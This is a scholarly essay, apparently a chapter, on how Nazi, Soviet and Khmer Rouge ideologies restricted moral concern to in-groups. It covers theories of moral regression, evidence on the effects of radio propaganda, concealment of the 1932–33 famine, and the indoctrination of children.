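The fullest account of the German case is *The Nazi Conscience* (2003), by the historian Claudia Koonz. Koonz argues that people's conscience governs what they must and must not do, and also to whom they may do it. She uses "Nazi conscience" to mean a code that demanded fairness and self-sacrifice, but only towards members of the "Aryan" community.

Koonz finds four assumptions behind this code. The first was that a people, or *Volk*, lives like an organism and can die, so individuals must make sacrifices to keep it alive. The second was that each people develops values suited to its own nature. Some anthropologists of the time took this as a reason for tolerance, but Nazi theorists concluded that no universal morality existed and that their own values were superior. The third justified aggression against "undesirable" populations in conquered lands. Koonz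 thinks all three had parallels abroad. For the third, she quotes an American newspaper editorial in which L. Frank Baum, author of the *Wizard of Oz* books, called for the annihilation of the remaining American Indians. The fourth assumption, that a government may strip assimilated citizens of legal protection because of their ancestry, had no close precedent in 1933.

Party writers often took familiar religious teaching and changed one word. In the early 1930s Goebbels published a catechism for Nazi speakers. Its first commandment was to love Germany above all else and one's "ethnic comrade" as oneself, where the Gospel has "neighbour". The teachers' manual that restricted the Golden Rule to racial comrades made the same change for schoolchildren. According to Buchanan and Powell, whose account of the manual comes from Koonz's book, it also told teachers to help pupils distinguish comrades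 from "inferior types" and to teach that Jews were dangerous and subhuman. Children taught this way still learned to share and to imagine themselves in another's place, but only towards children who were not Jewish.

Koonz recounts the experience of Alfons Heck, a member of the Hitler Youth who in 1940 watched the Gestapo take away his best friend, Heinz, along with all the other Jews in his village. Heck recalled thinking what a misfortune it was that Heinz was Jewish, and he accepted the deportation as just. His account shows that someone could remain fond of a Jewish friend without objecting to his deportation, though one man's memory of his boyhood cannot show how common this reaction was.

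Koonz believes most Germans became antisemitic after 1933. A comparison of the popular press in five European countries suggests that Germans had previously been among the least antisemitic, and antisemitism did little to attract new Nazi voters between 1928 and 1932. She concludes that Germans became antisemites because they were Nazis, not the other way round. This is probably too simple. Newspapers are an uncertain guide to private opinion, and Koonz herself says that a "polite" antisemitism was common in Germany, as it was in much of the West. The attitudes of people who already thought it normal to keep Jews out of a club had to change less than her conclusion implies.

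### Class morality in the Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks used class to decide who deserved moral concern. In *The Tasks of the Youth Leagues*, a speech to some 600 young communists, Lenin (1920) said that communists had a morality but rejected any that came from God or claimed to stand above class. Theirs was "entirely subordinated to the interests of the proletariat's class struggle". He counted as moral whatever helped to destroy the old exploiting society and unite working people. Taken literally, this definition permits any act, including theft, lying and killing, if it serves those aims.

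Lenin supported this definition with appeals to ordinary compassion. He complained that under capitalism nobody cared for the old and the sick, and he asked the young communists to teach people to read, grow vegetables and help distribute food. In his main example, a peasant who keeps surplus grain while other people go without bread "becomes an exploiter". Lenin imagined him calculating that the hungrier people were, the more they would pay. Most moral traditions condemn a man who hoards food in a famine. But almost any household that had grown more than it ate could fit Lenin's description, and the officials who wanted the grain decided how much a household needed. Lenin distinguished rich peasants, whose resistance he said the party had to crush, from working peasants, whom it should win over, but he gave his listeners no clear way to tell them apart.

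In *Bringing Up The Young Generation* (1922), Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's leading theorists, disliked the phrase "communist morality" because to him morality meant obeying commands whose source nobody could explain. He thought communists needed only practical rules, just as a carpenter who wants to make a stool has to plane the wood. But much of what he asked of young communists looks like morality. He wanted them to defend the honour of their class, practise comradeship, give up drink and tobacco, and develop an "absolutely instinctive" hatred of class opponents. This last demand conflicted with his promise to get rid of everything people obeyed without understanding, since an instinctive hatred needs no thought.

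In theory, class depended on what a person owned and how he earned his living, but during collectivisation officials often had quotas of kulaks to find and filled them from tax lists and neighbours' accusations. A poor peasant who objected could be labelled a "kulak henchman", so the label covered disobedience as well as wealth.

Lev Kopelev was about twenty when he went to Ukrainian villages with a travelling newspaper that supported the grain collections. In his memoir, *Education of a True Believer* (1980), he asks how he could have taken part. He describes his generation as converts to a religion, with Stalin as its high priest. Production figures thrilled him, as when the Stalingrad factory reached 120 tractors a day. He believed that collectivisation would guarantee food for the cities and free the peasants from ignorance. Newspapers described all kinds of work as a "struggle", and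 the struggle for grain sounded like part of the same great effort.

Once collectors believed that the peasants were hiding grain, they no longer saw the peasants' hunger as evidence against the policy. Kopelev quotes a journal for village agitators from January 1933, which insisted that there was grain and that activists had only to break kulak resistance. Another paper accused peasants of keeping grain in store while starving themselves and their families to stir up discontent. A reader who believed this could look at a starving child and blame the parents. Some villages were coping while others only ten or twenty kilometres away were dying, and even honest people took this as a sign that local leaders had failed to drive out the enemies. When the party dismissed the head of the Kharkov region, believers took this as proof that it was correcting abuses.

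The August 1932 law on collective-farm property described offenders as "enemies of the people". Kopelev calls this the first official use of the phrase, but the Bolsheviks had already applied it to the leaders of the liberal Kadet party in 1917. The 1932 law widened the category, so that a villager who picked up leftover grain now came under the same heading as a political opponent.

Kopelev wrote decades later as a dissident, and he may have made his younger self seem more consistent than he was. But the memoir is unflattering to him, which is a reason to believe it. His later life shows how the party treated sympathy for people it considered enemies. According to Kirkus Reviews, he was charged with spreading "bourgeois humanism" and pity for the enemy when he protested against Red Army atrocities in East Prussia. Corin, in *Lev Kopelev*, quotes his eventual view that people need "firm and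 definite moral laws", including compassion, whereas Lenin had told the young communists that an eternal morality was a fable.

### Base people and new people in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge divided people into "base" and "new" mainly by where they had been living when the war ended, so a farmer who had fled to Phnom Penh to escape the bombing ranked below a cousin who had stayed in the village. Many cooperatives also ranked full-rights members above candidates, and candidates above "depositees", who were mostly evacuees from the towns. Hard work and obedience could in principle raise a person's rank, but having been a soldier, teacher or official of the old government could be fatal.

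The historian Henri Locard collected the slogans that survivors remembered hearing from Khmer Rouge officials. In the best known, officials told the new people that to keep them was no gain and to lose them was no loss. This made a person's right to live depend on usefulness to the revolution. Cadres justified killing the families of supposed enemies with another slogan, which was that anyone digging up weeds should also remove the roots. A third was that it was better to kill an innocent person by mistake than to leave an enemy alive. Survivors' wording varies, and the slogans are better evidence of what people heard than of what the cadres believed.

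The same movement set strict standards for its own members. Its soldiers learned twelve rules, which required them to serve workers and peasants humbly, behave properly towards women, and take nothing from the people, not even a single pepper. The rules also required a burning hatred of the enemy. A young soldier could follow every rule while guarding starving evacuees, because the evacuees did not count as "the people."

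### How a belief in danger can undo moral progress

Buchanan and Powell offer a theory of why such appeals work. They argue that wide moral concern is unlikely where people face physical insecurity, infectious disease, fierce competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. Humans evolved in these conditions, which made it dangerous to treat strangers as equals, and in their view we inherited a flexible moral psychology as a result. People who grow up in safety can extend their concern widely, but people who see outsiders as a threat tend to withdraw it. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it spreads and lasts only where life has become fairly secure.

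A leader can therefore reverse moral progress in two ways. He can make life harsher by starting a war or wrecking the institutions through which groups cooperate. Or he can convince people that outsiders threaten them when they do not, because people respond to the threats they perceive. Germany before the Second World War is a good example of the second. Koonz stresses that the country was at peace, its economy was recovering, and the people whom the Nazis presented as a mortal danger were less than one per cent of the population.

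According to Buchanan and Powell, the false belief grows out of common errors of thought. It begins with essentialising, which means treating the members of a group as if they shared a hidden nature that fixed how they behave. Buchanan and Powell cite Lawrence Hirschfeld's finding that children sort people into such kinds very early. Adults have to tell children which groups matter, so children are not born racist. German teachers, for example, taught pupils to identify Jews by the supposed shape of their noses.

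Once people think of a group in this way, a single bad case can count against everyone in it. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie calls this error generic overgeneralisation. It seems to apply only to very bad behaviour: news of one Jewish swindler might confirm a prejudice, but a Jewish doctor who treated poor patients for nothing would count as an exception. Buchanan and Powell explain the difference by the unequal cost of two mistakes. Suppose that shunning a harmless stranger loses a trade worth 1, while trusting a dangerous stranger does damage worth 100. If *p* is the probability that the stranger is dangerous, shunning him is the better bet whenever

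100*p* > 1 − *p*

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about one per cent. Someone who followed this rule would do better than someone who trusted every stranger, even though he would misjudge most of the strangers he met.

Dehumanising people makes violence against them easier. When Nazi propagandists compared Jews to plague-carrying rats or a deadly bacillus, they aroused a fear of infection and weakened the ordinary reluctance to hurt a human being. Buchanan and Powell call such language a backhanded tribute to moral progress, because propagandists need to persuade people that the victims are less than human only if most people already think that human beings as such deserve consideration.

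Most people can't check claims about heredity or disease themselves, so they rely on doctors, scientists and teachers, and a regime can exploit that trust. Koonz gives the best evidence of this. Most Germans disliked crude racist abuse and street violence, and Goebbels' ministry mostly avoided racial hatred in popular entertainment before the war. Only three of the roughly 2,000 films it approved between 1933 and 1939 were openly antisemitic. Educated people did more of the persuading. Walter Gross, a 29-year-old doctor, ran the party's Office of Racial Politics, and prominent scholars such as the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the legal theorist Carl Schmitt helped make antisemitism respectable.

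The resulting policies could appear to confirm the beliefs behind them. Officials who forced Jews into crowded quarters without proper sanitation could cite the outbreaks that followed as proof that Jews spread disease.

Buchanan and Powell also apply the theory to eugenics, where the supposed threat came from inside society. Eugenicists called "bad" heredity an infection and its carriers parasites, and they calculated what each generation of "defectives" would cost. They argued that the emergency justified suspending individual rights, as a lethal plague might. A German who accepted this could regard a disabled neighbour who had done nothing to anyone as a threat.

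The theory is hard to test because almost every persecution comes with talk of danger, so a historian who looks for a perceived threat will nearly always find one. Buchanan and Powell say that a single observation need not be able to refute the theory, and that it is better judged by whether it helps to explain things. This is reasonable up to a point, but a more demanding test would look at societies where frightening propaganda was just as common and most people kept treating the target group decently.

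### Sound principles applied to false descriptions

In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) ask why moral upbringing did not stop the people who carried out the Nazi killings. They answer that people could keep their basic principles but misunderstand the situations to which they applied them. They build on the philosopher Barbara Herman, who argues that nobody can use an abstract principle without already knowing which features of a situation matter morally. A doctor has to recognise something as harm before "do no harm" can restrain him. People learn to recognise such features from the society around them, and Pauer-Studer and Velleman think this learning went wrong in Nazi Germany.

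Pauer-Studer and Velleman examine three men who left diaries or letters. Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist, joined a killing unit in the Soviet Union in 1942. He wrote to his wife that he had needed time to get used to the work and that the sight of dead women and children was not cheering. But he believed that the Jews had caused the war and that Germany was fighting for its existence, so he treated his revulsion as a weakness to overcome. He assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". Pauer-Studer and Velleman point out that he still valued moderation, but what he considered moderate lay halfway between following his conscience and outright sadism.

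Johann Paul Kremer, a 58-year-old anatomist, spent three months at Auschwitz in 1942 and attended the gassing of more than 10,000 people. After the first gassing he wrote that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy by comparison. Kremer had no respect for Nazi racial science, and wrote that there was no Aryan or Jewish science, only true and false science. But he never described the gassings in his diary as a crime. He picked out starving prisoners and took tissue samples as soon as an orderly had killed them. Pauer-Studer and Velleman suggest that he judged himself by the standards of a doctor and researcher. Other SS doctors compared choosing people for the gas chambers to deciding which of the wounded to treat in a battle.

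Felix Landau, an Austrian who had been a Nazi since he was fifteen, shot prisoners in the Lvov district in July 1941. In his diary he wondered what people were thinking as they dug their own graves, and found it strange that he felt no pity, but he wrote mostly about his mistress, his long hours and the lack of real combat. Pauer-Studer and Velleman are too generous when they say that Landau did not dehumanise Jews and does not seem to have hated them. He wrote that he had little wish to shoot defenceless people "even if they are only Jews", and he had twenty Jewish workers shot for refusing to work. He could see that his victims were human and still think their lives were worth less than other people's.

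Kretschmer fits Buchanan and Powell's theory well, because he had accepted the story of a threat. Kremer does not fit it, because he rejected the racial science and expressed no fear or hatred of the victims, but took part anyway. A belief in danger may therefore help explain why a society sets up such a system, but not everyone who works in it has to share that belief. Three men cannot represent all perpetrators, and people flatter themselves in diaries.

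### When the enemy was a neighbour

Neither account was designed for a country where victims and persecutors usually shared a language and an ethnicity. Russian activists deported Russian peasants, and most of the Khmer Rouge's victims were Khmer. But the Soviet state also took more grain from areas with more Ukrainians, and the Khmer Rouge singled out the Vietnamese and the Cham.

The errors that Buchanan and Powell describe still appear in these cases. In Marxist doctrine, class depended on economic position, so people could change it. Yet in 1918 Martin Latsis, a senior officer in the Bolshevik secret police, told investigators to ask about a suspect's class, origins and education instead of looking for evidence of what he had done. The police deported kulaks' children with their parents. Stalin's remark in 1935 that a son does not answer for his father suggests that officials had been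 punishing sons. The Khmer Rouge slogan about weeds and roots likewise treated guilt as inherited.

The Khmer Rouge leaders even cast people of their own ethnicity as foreign. In 1978 they accused Cambodians from the region next to Vietnam of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". They deported many of them and gave them blue-checked scarves. The deportees looked and spoke like everyone else, so local cadres needed the scarves to pick them out and treat them as a separate group.

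Dehumanising language was common too. Lenin called kulaks bloodsuckers, spiders and leeches in 1918, and a Khmer Rouge report of December 1976, probably by Pol Pot, described hidden traitors as "microbes" in the party. Deference to experts fits these cases less well. Soviet communists did present their doctrine as a science, and Kopelev admits he once took Stalin's evasions about the harvest for "dialectical intelligence". But the Khmer Rouge despised educated people and killed many or sent them to the fields. Its young cadres deferred to Angkar, which made no comparable appeal to scientists or doctors.

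Both countries had also suffered war and hunger, so it is hard to separate the effects of false beliefs from those of real hardship. More seriously, the theory does not explain why people excluded their own neighbours from moral concern. Hungry villagers who faced armed collectors from the towns might have been expected to unite against them, and many did. In some of the peasant disturbances of 1930, villagers tried to stop officials from dispossessing or deporting neighbours labelled kulaks. The idea of the class enemy seems to have persuaded young activists like Kopelev, who came from a factory newspaper, more easily than people who had known the supposed enemies all their lives.

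Pauer-Studer and Velleman's account fits Kopelev very well. He accepted a sound principle, that nobody should hoard food while others starve, and a false claim, that the peasants had plenty of grain. Given the correct facts, what the collectors did was wrong by that same principle.

Pauer-Studer and Velleman's view that people misapplied moral principles works less well for official doctrine. Lenin changed the principle itself when he made morality serve the class struggle, and Nazi theorists did so when they denied that universal values existed. The Khmer Rouge slogan that losing a person was no loss also abandons respect for persons rather than misapplying it. The view therefore seems to fit many followers but not some of the people who taught them.

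Even willing followers found the official view hard to maintain. The historian Jochen Hellbeck studied diaries kept under Stalin. Many of the diarists longed to merge their lives with the building of the new society, but almost none managed it for more than short periods. They complained that they could not reconcile what they saw with what the party called objective truth.

### Was "Nazi morality" a morality?

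Whether the Nazi code counts as a morality depends partly on the sense of the word. In the descriptive sense, a morality is any code that a group treats as binding and uses to praise and blame its members. The Nazi code fits this definition. Following it required real sacrifices, and some followers felt ashamed of acting selfishly. Pauer-Studer and Velleman discuss Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews. At his trial he gave a fairly accurate summary of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. He took pride in having refused exceptions for Jews with influential protectors, as if being consistent made deportation a duty.

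The Nazi code was probably a sincere morality for a committed minority, while many other people learned its vocabulary and only some of its convictions. Nazi leaders lied constantly, many officials stole from their victims, and the regime hid its worst crimes, which could suggest that the moral talk was a cover. Pauer-Studer and Velleman argue that the Nazis kept the extermination of the Jews secret because they expected the world to condemn it, though they did not think it wrong themselves. This may be true of Himmler and his officers, but it does not explain T4's false death certificates, which were meant for German families.

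In the normative sense, a morality is a code that gives people genuine reasons to act. Almost nobody would say that the Nazi code did, but it is harder to explain why it didn't. Herman considers its rules plainly invalid. She argues that individual Nazis could see who was a person and that German culture gave them ample means to question what the regime taught, so they were responsible for their false beliefs. Pauer-Studer and Velleman doubt that it was so simple. If people need their society's help to interpret moral principles, they cannot tell from the principles alone that their society has interpreted them badly. Public discussion might normally have exposed the error, but the regime had left no room for it.

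Pauer-Studer and Velleman do not conclude that a moral code is binding because it is consistent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives faithfully by the Mafia's code, and Christine Korsgaard conceded that his obligations are in some sense real. Pauer-Studer and Velleman do not say the same of Kretschmer's. They think the Nazi code failed because it rested on false beliefs about the world and gave people no workable understanding of their roles, which is why Kremer and Landau fell back on thinking of themselves as a doctor and a labourer.

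The first of these reasons is better than the second, because masters and overseers in a slave society may understand their roles well, and that doesn't justify slavery. But false belief doesn't fully explain the wrong either. If Nazi leaders had held only true beliefs and murdered Jews for their land, the murders would have been just as wrong. A more direct objection is that the code gave the victims' interests no weight, so nothing that happened to them could count against it.

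The Soviet code was easier to criticize on its own terms than the Nazi one, because communists claimed to be working for the eventual good of everyone, including the peasants. Kopelev could therefore argue that self-governing cooperatives would have been truer to the principles of 1917 than the bureaucratic serfdom Stalin created. A convinced Nazi who learned how much the Jews were suffering had no such principle to appeal to unless he returned to his earlier morality.

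## Propaganda and control of information

In 1933 Lev Kopelev believed that the villages were hiding grain, and he had no independent newspaper or honest statistics to check this against. A government that controls the media can affect conduct in three ways. It can persuade people, as when a listener with no firm opinion about Jews hears for years that they caused the last war and comes to believe it. It can signal what will go unpunished, as when a man who already hates his Jewish neighbour hears a minister praise a boycott and concludes that the police will not come if he breaks the neighbour's window, though his opinion of the neighbour has not changed. The government can also hide facts from people who would object if they knew them.

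Of persuasion, signalling and concealment, only persuasion changes moral attitudes. Signalling releases hostility that already exists, and concealment can leave a decent person's principles intact but useless. All three can produce the same conduct, so they are hard to tell apart afterwards. The most careful attempt to separate them uses evidence from German radio.

### How German radio changed sides twice

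Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. A 1926 regulation kept politics off the air, and the 1928 election had no campaign broadcasts. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's reparations payments. The government used the radio to oppose it, and from then on stations carried more and more political news and speeches favourable to the republic. They gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Chancellor Franz von Papen appeared on the radio nine times during the November 1932 campaign, while the Nazis did not appear at all.

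The second change came when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the radio stations. Nazi officials had made four radio appearances in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March they made 28, and Hitler alone spoke 16 times. The only other party with access was their conservative coalition partner.

Places with good radio reception tended to be richer and more urban, so comparing the Nazi vote in places with and without radio would prove little. The researchers instead estimated signal strength in 958 districts and 1,391 cities, using the position, frequency and power of every transmitter and a model of how radio waves cross uneven ground. They then looked at how the vote changed within each district from one election to the next, which largely removes the effect of lasting features such as a Catholic majority.

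Adena and colleagues found that Nazi gains were smaller in places with a strong radio signal while the stations opposed the party, and larger once the stations supported it, as would be expected if radio mattered. A hidden difference between districts could have produced this pattern only if its effect had also reversed early in 1933. The researchers also checked outcomes from before political broadcasting began and found no effect of radio.

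In September 1930, when the Nazis did not yet control radio, they won 18.2 per cent of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the party won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without those broadcasts. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. Radio also helped the party recruit members in 1933, though it had not affected membership before the Nazis controlled it.

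These effects are modest. Hostile radio did not stop the Nazi vote from rising sevenfold between 1928 and 1930. But 2.9 per cent of the vote in March 1933 was more than a million people, and Hitler's coalition won only about 52 per cent. Without those votes, the coalition would have fallen just short of a majority, assuming its conservative partner's vote stayed the same. It would very probably have kept power anyway, since the police were already arresting its opponents.

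The estimate for 1933 may be too high. *Audiences of Nazism*, by the historian Weckel, reports that 25.4 per cent of German households owned a radio that year. If the broadcasts swayed only people in those households, the estimate implies that about one in nine of them changed their vote within five weeks. That is a large share, especially since the Nazi campaign targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Neighbours often listened together and discussed what they had heard, so the share of listeners who changed their vote was probably smaller, but the calculation is still a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

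### Propaganda against Jews

Antisemitic broadcasting grew unevenly. The Nazis used the radio to call for the boycott of Jewish businesses in April 1933, but broadcast relatively little antisemitic material in the next two years. It became prominent with the Nuremberg Laws in September 1935, faded, and returned after the shooting of a German diplomat in November 1938. From the beginning of 1939, listeners heard constant claims of a worldwide Jewish conspiracy.

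Votes cast after the summer of 1933 are a poor measure of what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues used two others. The first was the number of Jews deported from each city to concentration camps before 1942. They believe most of these deportations resulted from denunciations by ordinary Germans. The second was the number of openly antisemitic letters sent from each city to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi weekly devoted to hatred of Jews, between 1935 and 1938. Both numbers were higher in cities with more exposure to Nazi radio.

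The effect of Nazi radio varied widely between places. It was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which the researchers judged by whether the inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, or by how many had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. It was also stronger where landholding had been very unequal in 1895, which they took as a sign of popular discontent. But in places that had a sizeable Jewish community and no such history of antisemitism, exposure to the broadcasts reduced deportations and letters.

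The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth showed that towns whose inhabitants murdered Jews in the fourteenth century were also more antisemitic than other towns in the twentieth, including in the 1930s.

### Persuasion or permission

Adena and colleagues treat the backfire as evidence that radio did more than signal that attacks on Jews would go unpunished. Suppose signalling had been the only effect. In a town full of antisemites, the broadcasts would have released many denunciations, and in a tolerant town few or none. Nowhere would they have made people denounce their neighbours *less*. Since they apparently did, some listeners must have reacted to the message itself, by disbelieving it and thinking worse of the government behind it. In symbols, the total effect *E* on conduct is

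*E* = *P* + *S*

where *P* is the effect of persuasion and *S* the effect of signalling. If *S* is never below zero, a negative *E* means that *P* must be negative too.

This argument is good for the tolerant towns but much weaker for the others. Where *E* is positive, *P* might be large, or it might be zero and signalling might account for the whole effect. Adena and colleagues say only that at least part of the effect probably came from persuasion or dissuasion, which is fair, but they can demonstrate only dissuasion. The argument does not show that radio made indifferent people in antisemitic towns hate Jews.

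The letters to *Der Stürmer* are especially poor evidence that propaganda converted people. According to Weckel, the writers denounced fellow citizens by name for using Jewish shops, and some were impatient for all Jews to be killed. Such people hardly needed persuading, though a broadcast might have convinced them that it was time to write.

The deportation count may partly reflect official planning, because it runs to the end of 1941. In October 1940 and again from October 1941, the authorities deported whole groups of German Jews by central order, without waiting for denunciations. Radio could also have lowered the count without changing anyone's mind about Jews, since Jewish families who heard the threats on the radio may have left sooner. This might have happened mainly in tolerant towns, because in hostile ones the neighbours' hostility would already have been warning enough. This explanation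 is speculative, but it would produce the same pattern.

Persuasion and signalling can also work against each other. Huang's survey experiment in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* found that crude, heavy-handed messages from a Chinese propaganda campaign could worsen people's opinion of the government while making them less willing to protest, because such messages display state power. If German propaganda worked similarly, people in tolerant towns may have found the broadcasts repellent and declined to write to *Der Stürmer*, which took no courage, but still concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

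### Why many historians doubt that propaganda did much

Goebbels claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. This cannot be right, because they had almost no access to it until Hitler was already chancellor, and Adena and colleagues' estimates suggest that until then radio had cost them votes. Clemens Zimmermann, whom they cite as a sceptic, argued in 2006 that Goebbels's boasting had misled later historians into thinking the propaganda was effective. Weckel similarly complains that too many scholars believed Hitler and Goebbels, who wrote a good deal about their mastery of the masses. Belief in the propaganda's power also suited people who wanted to excuse their own conduct. On trial at Nuremberg in 1946, the former armaments minister Albert Speer said that radio and loudspeakers had deprived eighty million people of independent thought.

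Newspapers provide good evidence for the sceptics. Hung, in *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, describes how the big liberal publishers repeatedly attacked Hitler in papers with millions of readers, many of whom voted for him anyway. Hermann Ullstein, from one of the publishing families, later thought that half of his firm's readers had privately come to support Hitler while still buying its papers. The firm was one of the Nazis' strongest critics, but in December 1931, before the Nazis controlled the press, its management ordered editors to tone down their political coverage as advertising fell and some readers cancelled over the partisan tone. A week later one of its papers exposed a secret Nazi plan for a private air force, and the firm removed the editor.

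Hung goes too far in taking the readers' behaviour as a prime example of how little influence the media have. Nobody knows how those readers would have voted if they had never seen a liberal paper, and the radio figures for 1930 show that a message can reduce a party's vote by several points even when the party still makes large gains.

Listeners were also hard to control. In November 1933 Hitler gave a broadcast speech to factory workers in Berlin. A nineteen-year-old gardener's apprentice, listening with her employer's family, found herself shouting "Heil Hitler" along with the crowd. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor, heard the same broadcast and compared Hitler's voice to a sect leader's whine. Many people wanted music. In May 1933 Goebbels had cut broadcast speeches to two a month because listeners were tired of them.

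In 1983 the historian Ian Kershaw argued, in Weckel's summary, that the success of Nazi propaganda depended on what people already thought. Appeals to hatred of the political left and trust in a strong leader did well because they built on values that many Germans held. Many Germans were prejudiced against Jews and knew little about them, since few had regular contact with them, but in Kershaw's view racial propaganda produced more indifference than enthusiasm. Talk of national unity had limited success among people who could see class divisions for themselves. Most Germans also remained afraid of another war despite the regime's efforts to prepare them for it.

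Kershaw's account and the radio estimates agree more than either side's language suggests. Zimmermann is right that propaganda did not create the Nazis' mass support, but the statistical method can detect a three-point shift in an election that diaries and circulation figures could never reveal. Because the method compares places with more and less radio, however, it misses anything that affected every district alike, such as the closure of the left-wing press or the disappearance of open political argument. The loss of rival information may well have mattered more than the broadcasts.

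### Evidence from present-day dictatorships

Recent research supports parts of Kershaw's account and complicates others. Shirikov argues in *Propaganda That Sells* that Russian state media build trust by affirming what sympathetic viewers already believe. If most of the public is sympathetic, the government can ignore the sceptics. In Nazi Germany, too, radio propaganda worked best on people already inclined to agree.

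*Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a conference paper of April 2026, pools and reanalyses experiments and concludes that propaganda works about equally well across a wide range of audiences, both in improving their view of a government's performance and in shifting their views on policy. On this evidence, a backfire like the one in tolerant German towns may be unusual. But persuading people that the economy is doing well is very different from turning them against their neighbours. Germans could also switch off a programme they disliked, whereas participants in an experiment usually see whatever the researchers show them.

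How closely people attend to propaganda also seems to affect how well it works. In the experiment behind *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, 1,176 Russians spent four weeks analysing television news coverage. Some studied only state channels, while others compared them with a more balanced source. Two weeks later, both groups supported the government less, but they trusted state television as much as before and kept watching it. Propaganda heard in the background between songs may therefore work better than a speech people examine closely, which would make Goebbels's turn to light entertainment shrewder than it looks.

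Most such research covers ordinary times. *Twisted Tongue*, a 2025 study of China, points out that people have more reason to scrutinise official messages during a crisis, and that theoretical models predict propaganda will be less effective then. March 1933 was a crisis, yet five weeks of radio seem to have gained votes. Repression is one possible explanation. In the mathematical model of *The Dictator's Dilemma*, persuasion works better when opponents face harsher punishment and when the government has removed the most sceptical citizens from the audience. Both conditions were developing in Germany that month, so the 2.9 points may be partly due to repression by the SA and the police.

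### How the Soviet government hid a famine

Lenin's government acknowledged the famine of 1921. The writer Maxim Gorky appealed for help from abroad, and by the summer of 1922 the American Relief Administration was feeding about ten million people a day. When famine returned in 1932–33, Stalin's government denied it, sought no foreign relief and continued to export grain.

Soviet newspapers reported harvest campaigns and saboteurs but left out the deaths from famine. Early in 1933 the head of the secret police in Ukraine, Vsevolod Balytsky, told his officers to pass information about hunger only to the top party secretary in each region, and only by word of mouth, so that no written reports would circulate. The government also barred foreign correspondents from visiting the famine areas without permission. Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist, got off a train in March 1933 and walked through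 Ukrainian villages. After he described the famine at a press conference in Berlin, Walter Duranty of the *New York Times* replied from Moscow that the Russians were hungry but not starving. Correspondents like Duranty needed Soviet visas to stay and a censor's approval to send their articles.

Censorship could not hide the famine from the peasants, or from townspeople in Kharkov who stepped around the bodies, but it kept them from learning how far the famine extended. Someone who had seen one starving district could therefore go on blaming its officials, as Kopelev's fellow believers did. People could not discuss the deaths in public as an established fact, and many were afraid to mention them at all. In Leningrad, far from the worst areas, a worker might have had only rumours and the sight of a few ragged newcomers as evidence.

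Soviet secrecy about the famine limits what anyone can infer from the lack of public protest. Many Soviet citizens never had to decide whether collective farms justified millions of deaths, because nobody told them that millions were dying. Like the false death certificates in Germany's T4 programme, the secrecy suggests that officials expected people to mind. But foreign policy could also explain it. Stalin wanted diplomatic recognition from the United States, which came in November 1933, and needed foreign buyers and lenders to keep trading with him.

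Soviet authorities continued to hide the famine for decades. Stalin suppressed the 1937 census, which had found about 162 million people, millions fewer than official projections. The police arrested the statisticians in charge and shot several of them. No Soviet leader in Ukraine publicly acknowledged the famine until December 1987, so two generations grew up unable to read about it in a Soviet history book.

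### Cambodia's isolation

The Khmer Rouge had less need to censor news because they abolished most of the ways to spread it. After April 1975 they shut down the newspapers and ended ordinary postal and telephone services. They expelled the foreigners who had taken refuge in the French embassy, trucking them to Thailand. Villagers needed permission to visit another cooperative. The party printed magazines for its own members and ran a radio station, but it spread propaganda mainly through village meetings.

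A family could count the dead in its own cooperative but had no reliable way to find out whether people were dying in the next province. Many Cambodians did not know who ruled them. The Communist Party of Kampuchea did not publicly reveal its existence until September 1977, after more than two years in power. Loth Suong learned that his brother, Pol Pot, was the country's leader only in 1978, when he saw a portrait of him in a communal dining hall.

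Outsiders had to rely on refugees and on the regime's broadcasts. François Ponchaud, a French priest who had lived in Cambodia for years, used both to describe the killing and starvation in *Cambodia: Year Zero* (1977). Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman replied that Western newspapers should treat refugees' stories with more caution. Ponchaud's account proved broadly correct, but no independent observer could check it while the borders were closed. Two American reporters visited in December 1978 on a tour that the regime controlled, a few weeks before it fell.

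The leaders were also badly informed. Their 1976 plan demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, though Cambodian fields had usually produced little more than one. Local officials who fell short had good reason to fear admitting it, so many reported success and delivered the state's share based on the inflated figures. This left the villagers who grew the rice with too little to eat. When the leaders in Phnom Penh could no longer overlook the hunger, they blamed traitors and began arresting the officials.

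## Schools and youth organisations

Unlike adults, a six-year-old had almost no memories to compare with official propaganda, so all three regimes worked hard to indoctrinate the young, teaching them persistently and shutting out rival views. They also had immediate uses for children, as informers and sometimes as soldiers.

### Nazi lessons and the Hitler Youth

The Nazis took over a working school system and purged its staff under the civil service law. By 1937 about 97 per cent of teachers belonged to the party's teachers' league. In September 1933 Prussia, the largest state, made heredity and racial science compulsory for pupils in their final year. But the education ministry did not issue its guidelines for secondary schools until 1938, so for several years many pupils used Weimar-era textbooks alongside new pamphlets.

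Racial teaching spread to subjects that had no obvious connection with race. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Taught to hate*, quote an arithmetic exercise that described Jews as aliens in Germany. It gave the population in 1933 as 66,060,000, of whom 499,682 were Jews, and pupils had to work out the percentage of aliens (about 0.76). A pupil had to accept, at least while he did the sum, that his Jewish classmates were foreigners. Another exercise, in a mathematics handbook edited by Adolf Dorner in the mid-1930s, gave the cost of building an asylum as 6 million marks, and pupils had to work out how many houses at 15,000 marks each the same money would have bought (400).

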